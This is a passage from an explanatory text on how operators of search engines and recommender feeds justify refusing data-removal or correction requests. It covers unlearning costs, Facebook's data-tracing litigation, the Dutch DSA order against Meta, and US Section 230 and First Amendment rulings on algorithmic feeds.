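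Deleting a model is technically simple, so none of these companies could plausibly have called it impossible. If a company then trains a new model on data it may lawfully use, it has carried out exact unlearning in the most expensive way. However, the orders are weak evidence about the cost. All three companies settled, so no court heard evidence on how hard the models would be to replace, and none of the models ran a large search engine or feed. The FTC was also dealing with whole collections of improperly obtained data. Ana made her 12 purchases willingly and the shop recorded them lawfully, so deleting the shop's entire model because of them would be disproportionate.

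### A Dutch order to change a feed

A recent ruling in a case brought by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, requires Meta to change how it recommends content. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that does not use profiling (predictions from a user's personal data). Facebook and Instagram had such an option, but the apps returned to the profiled feed when people closed and reopened them.

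On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to give Dutch users easy access to a feed not based on profiling and to remember their choice. It gave Meta two weeks to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal, and argued that the European Commission, not national courts, should enforce the Digital Services Act. The order changes which feed a user sees and how long that choice lasts, so Meta could comply without changing any parameters of the model behind the profiled feed.

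## Testing an operator's reasons for refusing

If Ana's shop answers her request with "we can't do that", it could mean any of five things, and each needs different evidence.

| What the operator means | When it is true | What evidence would show it |
|---|---|---|
| No known method exists | Nobody can make this correction on this kind of system by the deadline | A precise description of the task, and the results of serious attempts |
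| It costs too much | A method works, but its cost is out of proportion to the harm | Measured computing and staff time, for one request and for all the similar ones expected |
| Our systems can't trace the data | Copies have spread to places that nobody has listed | A list of systems, and answers from the engineers who run them |
| It would damage other results | Even the narrowest correction changes results that other people want | Rankings before and after the change, including those closest to it |
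| We don't want to | The operator could do it but prefers not to | The same kind of change, already made for another purpose |

Whether an operator's reason for refusing holds up often depends on which part of the service the operator is talking about. An engineer can truthfully say that the shop can't lower Ana's score for wine inside the model without changing other scores. But if a manager then tells Ana that the shop can't take wine off her page, the manager is wrong, because a filter would remove it.

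### When no method exists

An operator can nearly always hide an item it can identify, and it can remove data by training a new model without that data. An operator's claim that no method exists is therefore credible only for narrower tasks, such as removing one purchase from a deep network within seconds and proving that the result matches retraining. Neighbourhood-based recommenders can already delete a purchase in under a second, but Lubitzsch and colleagues call speeding up approximate unlearning for neural recommenders an open question.

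An operator that makes this claim should say what it tried. Google lost the technical argument in Max Mosley's Hamburg case because it discussed existing programs but reported no attempt to improve them. The claim can also go out of date. Neighbourhood-aware unlearning, which removes spam from recommenders that generate identifiers, appeared only in 2026, so an operator that refused such a request in 2025 should reconsider it.

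### What companies say about cost

Companies publish little about how they handle deletions in their models. Lubitzsch and colleagues interviewed team leaders for *ERASE* whose companies wait for the next weekly or monthly retraining. The team leaders doubted that existing unlearning methods were efficient enough to use.

These companies do remove the data, but late. On a monthly schedule, a customer whose request arrives just after a run has started could wait a month for the next run and another day for it to finish, which is slightly longer than the month European law normally allows for a response. The doubts about unlearning were reasonable, since most of the methods in the benchmark were too slow or too inaccurate. The main text of *ERASE* doesn't name the companies or give the number of interviews, so it is hard to know how typical the answers are.

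The cost of a deletion depends on how many requests share a training run and whether that run was already scheduled. Suppose a run takes 24 hours on 64 rented processors at $3 an hour each, or $4,608. An extra run for Ana alone would cost the shop the full amount. If 1,000 customers' requests shared the extra run, it would cost the shop less than $5 per request, and leaving their purchases out of the next scheduled run would cost almost nothing. An operator that quotes the price of retraining should also say how many requests would share the run and when it would have retrained anyway.

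Deciding whether to grant a request sometimes costs more than the computing needed to carry it out. Google received about 178,000 delisting requests in the last year of its published figures. If each took half an hour to review, Google would need about 50 full-time reviewers.

### Facebook and the data it could not trace

An operator has to find data before it can delete it. In April 2022 Vice reported on a leaked document that privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising division had written the year before. They said the company lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability over how our systems use data", so it couldn't confidently promise regulators not to use certain data for certain purposes. They compared users' data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake, and asked how anyone could get the ink back into the bottle.

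A Facebook spokesperson replied that the document did not show the company was breaking privacy law, because it left out Facebook's extensive processes and controls. Company representatives conceded that Facebook did not have technical control over every piece of data, but said that when users opted out of advertising use, a flag followed their data through its systems. If so, Facebook could control the use of some data where it had built the tools. A former employee told Vice that the document was damning but also gave Facebook legal cover, since a company of its size could plausibly claim not to know what data it held.

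A lawsuit by Facebook users tested a similar claim. They sued over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of people without their consent. The *Amended Order Regarding Production of Named Plaintiff Data* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened when the plaintiffs asked for the data Facebook held on them.

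The plaintiffs made the request in November 2019. Facebook handed over more than a million pages, mostly from the tool that lets any user download their own information. In October 2020 it argued that the remaining data was outside the scope of the case and that the company could not reasonably collect it. The judge ruled that the plaintiffs were also entitled to data from other companies and to whatever Facebook had inferred about them. A year later Facebook had produced nothing more.

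Daniel Garrie, a court-appointed expert, then asked for a list of the systems that might contain the plaintiffs' data. When Facebook supplied names without descriptions, he ordered it to explain what each system was for. He questioned its engineers over the next three months.

At a March 2022 hearing about 55 of these systems, engineering director Eugene Zarashaw said that no single person could explain what they all stored and that finding out would take "a significant team effort" (The Intercept, 2022). He added that Facebook's engineers produced few diagrams or documents, and that the code often served as its own documentation. Meta responded that its systems are sophisticated and that nobody should be surprised that one engineer can't answer every question (Vice, *Facebook Engineers Admit They Don't Know What They Do With Your Data*).

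Meta was partly right, but the company as a whole could find much of the data. By July 2022 Facebook had agreed to produce the plaintiffs' advertising interests, the advertisements they had seen and clicked, and records of their activity outside Facebook. It had also identified 11,051 tables that might contain more. The plaintiffs had first asked for five rows from every table, which Garrie thought would yield tens of thousands of mostly useless rows. He preferred Facebook's offer to disclose every table's column names and search 500 of the tables, with each side choosing half. He found that the burden of searching most of the remaining systems outweighed the likely value of their data.

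The claim that Facebook could not reasonably collect the data was wrong for some systems and roughly right for others, and it took more than two and a half years to find out which systems were which.

The plaintiffs wanted copies of their data, not its removal from a model, but the same approach would help with a deletion request because an operator has to find a user's records before it can unlearn them. A tester could also open an account, buy something unusual, ask the operator to delete the record of the purchase, and have engineers search every listed system for the account number. If they find a copy, the deletion has failed, but even if they find none, a system missing from the list may still hold one.

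### Damage to other results

Editing a model often causes damage elsewhere, and even filters can block too much. When Mosley sued in Paris, Google argued that a filter could hide legitimate coverage of the court case, according to The Journal's *French court orders Google to block search results*. This is a good objection to a filter that matches words, but one that matches nine specific pictures would block a news report only if the report reproduced one of them or something very similar.

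An operator can test the claim without affecting anyone by running the old and corrected rankings on the same logged requests, showing users only the old one, and counting the differences. The test should use the narrowest correction available, which for Ana is a filter on her account rather than a change to the model.

### Good and bad reasons for not wanting to

Operators seldom say that they are refusing a correction because they don't want to make it. Outsiders can often tell that this is the reason, because the operator already makes similar changes to handle copyright complaints, comply with election law or promote its own choices. Google was fairly open about its unwillingness in the Equustek case, which it fought mainly on legal grounds.

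Some motives are commercial. Ana's shop makes money from selling wine, and a feed that shows fewer gripping posts may lose viewing time. An operator that admits it can correct one result may also receive thousands of similar requests. Once people know how a correction works, some will abuse it, for example by filing false complaints about a competitor.

Operators also have sound reasons to resist. Someone who wants an accurate article hidden is asking the operator to keep it from everyone who searches for their name. Daphne Keller, who represented Google in the Paris case, wrote that nobody holds paper makers or printing press builders responsible for what their customers print. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a printing press doesn't determine which pages people see first. Still, if a search engine hides everything people complain about, those with something to conceal will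 decide what others can read.

Making exceptions for whoever complains most persistently also treats people unequally, because those who can afford lawyers will get better results than those who can't. Many demands are also mistaken or unjustified. Google has declined to delist almost half of the web addresses it has decided on under European privacy law. Some of those refusals may have been wrong, but an operator that granted every request would have hidden all of those addresses.

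An operator with such reasons should state them. A court can weigh free expression against privacy or commercial harm, as the Canadian judges did in Equustek's case. It can't do this properly if the operator says only that the correction is impossible.

### How American law treats control over a feed

In the United States, what an operator says about its control over a feed can affect whether people can sue it. The immunity in Section 230, which Google used against Equustek's order, covers content that others provide. The First Amendment protects the operator's own speech, which can include editorial choices about other people's posts.

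Control over content was a legal risk even before Section 230. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it screened its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 the next year in response.

In July 2024 the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a feed reflecting a platform's editorial judgments is the platform's own expression. It did not decide whether this applies to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. Eight weeks later, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and nearby states, applied the ruling to Section 230 in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (Shwartz, 2024, majority opinion).

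The case was about Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after TikTok's For You page recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Her mother sued, and a lower court dismissed the case under Section 230, but the appeals court reversed the dismissal. It reasoned that if a curated feed is TikTok's own speech under the First Amendment, it can't also be someone else's speech under Section 230. TikTok had conceded that the algorithm described in the complaint was indistinguishable from those in *Moody*. The judges added that they might have ruled differently if Nylah had found the video by searching for it. They did not decide whether TikTok was responsible for her death.

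Other courts have mostly disagreed with *Anderson*. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit dismissed a claim that Facebook had helped radicalise the man who killed nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015. The court treated ranking posts as part of publishing them, which Section 230 protects (Goldman, *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*). It also found that the complaint failed under South Carolina law, according to Meta's brief to the Supreme Court (Meta, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Stohr, *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting*).

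A New York appeals court went further that year in lawsuits over the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo. It held that both Section 230 and the First Amendment protect recommendation algorithms, according to Mondaq. New York's highest court upheld the dismissal of the lawsuits by four votes to three on 23 November 2026 (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). But for Meta, Alphabet and Reddit it relied on causation, finding that the gunman's actions were not a foreseeable result of how the companies designed their platforms. It limited this reasoning to cases like this one, where the alleged addiction harmed the gunman rather than the people suing (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). The court has not yet decided how Section 230 applies to an ordinary claim about an addictive feed.

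Some judges elsewhere want to narrow the protection. In *Doe v. Meta*, Judge Berzon of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, urged the full court to reconsider whether Section 230 protects recommendations at all (Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*).

Operators also run the opposite risk, of claiming too little control, as a Californian case shows. TikTok, Meta and Google asked a federal court to block a state law that restricts personalised feeds for minors, arguing that the feeds were protected speech. Judge Davila refused on 5 August 2026 in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026). He wrote that the companies were "not making any decisions about what content will be 'interesting'" because they relied on predictions from users' characteristics and past behaviour. Swift (2026), in *Google, TikTok, Meta lose bid to block California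 'addictive feed' law*, reports that the judge compared the algorithms to a mirror. The judge later refused to suspend the rules while the companies appealed (MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026)).

| What the operator says about its feed | Section 230 | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| "We choose what people see" | No protection for such recommendations in the Third Circuit, but protection in the Fourth | Protected under *Moody* |
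| "The model only predicts what each user will watch" | Left open by the Third Circuit | Left open in *Moody*; probably unprotected, according to Davila |

Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues that Davila's order casts doubt on what lawyers had tended to assume, that a feed which lost one protection would gain the other, so an operator could lose both. *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* warns of a "new moderator's dilemma", in which sorting content exposes a platform to lawsuits. A cautious operator might then stop sorting, or remove anything risky, including much that is lawful and useful.

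These rulings give operators a reason to describe their control carefully, but little reason to deny that they can hide a result. In *Anderson*, TikTok's legal risk came from recommending the video, not from admitting that it could have removed the video. Judge Matey, who wrote separately, would have let the mother sue because TikTok allegedly kept recommending such videos after it knew that children had died. On that view, a complaint increases an operator's risk by informing the operator of the danger, and falsely claiming to be unable to act would hardly help.

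Section 230 can also prevent outsiders from checking an operator's claims. Walker (2026), in *Algorithmic Armor*, argues that because the courts dismissed the Charleston case early, the plaintiffs never got access to documents that might have revealed how Facebook's recommender worked. Without them, the plaintiffs could not show that it had steered the killer towards extremist groups. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed early appeals by Meta and TikTok because it considered Section 230 a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued (MLex, *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity*, 2026). More cases there may now reach the stage where operators must hand over documents. Meta is asking the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that lets the state pursue claims about addictive design (MediaPost, *Meta To SCOTUS*, 2026).

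### Seven questions for an operator

Someone whose request has been refused can ask the operator the following questions in order. The table gives the answers to expect for three requests: hiding one page in searches for one name, removing one user's history from the model behind a feed, and stopping a model from favouring angry posts.

| Question | One page, one name | One user's history | Angry posts |
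|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What exactly would have to change, and by when? | The results for that name, within days | The model's parameters, by the next full retraining | The share of angry posts in the feed, over months |
| 2. Do you already make such changes for other reasons? | Yes, if it delists pages in Europe | Perhaps, to remove spam accounts | Perhaps, through penalties for spam or gore |
| 3. Which systems are involved, and who runs them? | The index and the filter for names | Logs, stored histories, embeddings, backups and every model trained on them | The scoring rules, the model and any program that labels posts |
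| 4. What is the narrowest correction you have tried, and what else changed? | Almost nothing else should change | Little, if it retrains; more, if it uses approximate unlearning | Probably a lot |
| 5. What would it cost, for this request and for others like it? | Mostly the time of reviewers | Little in a scheduled run, much more in an extra one | Engineers' time and perhaps lost viewing |
| 6. If it cost nothing, would you do it? | Not if the public needs the page | Probably | Perhaps not, as an editorial choice |
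| 7. What will you do in the meantime, and how can others check? | Search for the name from several places | Filter the feed; inspect the deletion procedure | Publish the share of angry posts before and after |

Asking the questions in this order saves effort. An operator that already makes the same change elsewhere can hardly claim that no method exists, so the later questions can focus on cost and willingness. The sixth question comes after the one about cost so that the operator can't use the expense to avoid saying whether it objects in principle.

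When a person asks a search engine to remove an article from the results for their name, technical excuses for refusing are weak, because even a small search engine can compare a query with a list of names before it shows the results. An operator that refuses because the public needs the article should say so and defend that judgment. In the United States, the person usually has no legal right to the removal.

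If a user asks an operator to remove their history, it matters whether the next training run starts from scratch. Suppose an operator updates its model every night with that day's clicks, starting from the previous night's parameters. Deleting last year's clicks from the log would not remove their influence, because later runs never read that part of the log. The operator could truthfully say that it retrains daily, even though its model may reflect the deleted clicks for years. An operator that trains from scratch every month may be right that it can't remove their influence today, but it can do so at the next run by leaving out those clicks. In the meantime, it can delete the user's embedding and stored history, although other users' embeddings will still reflect the old clicks.

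The request about angry posts is the hardest, and an operator may have several good reasons to refuse it. People disagree about which posts are angry and how many a neutral feed would contain. A correction can also affect posts that nobody complained about. For example, X uses coefficients of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. If the operator lowered the reply coefficient to 2 because angry posts attract replies, friendly posts that attract replies would also score lower.

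| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to find a lost dog | 5% | 3% | 0.175 | 0.085 |
| Angry post | 4% | 3% | 0.170 | 0.080 |
| Recipe | 20% | 1% | 0.150 | 0.120 |

The angry post drops from second place to third, but the appeal for the lost dog loses first place to the recipe. A penalty for posts that a program labels as angry would not lower the appeal, but the program would make mistakes and might lower a justified complaint about a public official along with the insults. If a government demanded such a penalty, the operator could also object that the state was interfering with its editorial choices, and *Moody* supports the operator most on that point.

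The operator can still run a live test of the lower coefficient on a small, random group of users. The test would show how far the share of angry posts fell, which other posts lost readers and how much less time people spent on the feed. If the operator then refuses, it can publish those figures with its reasons.
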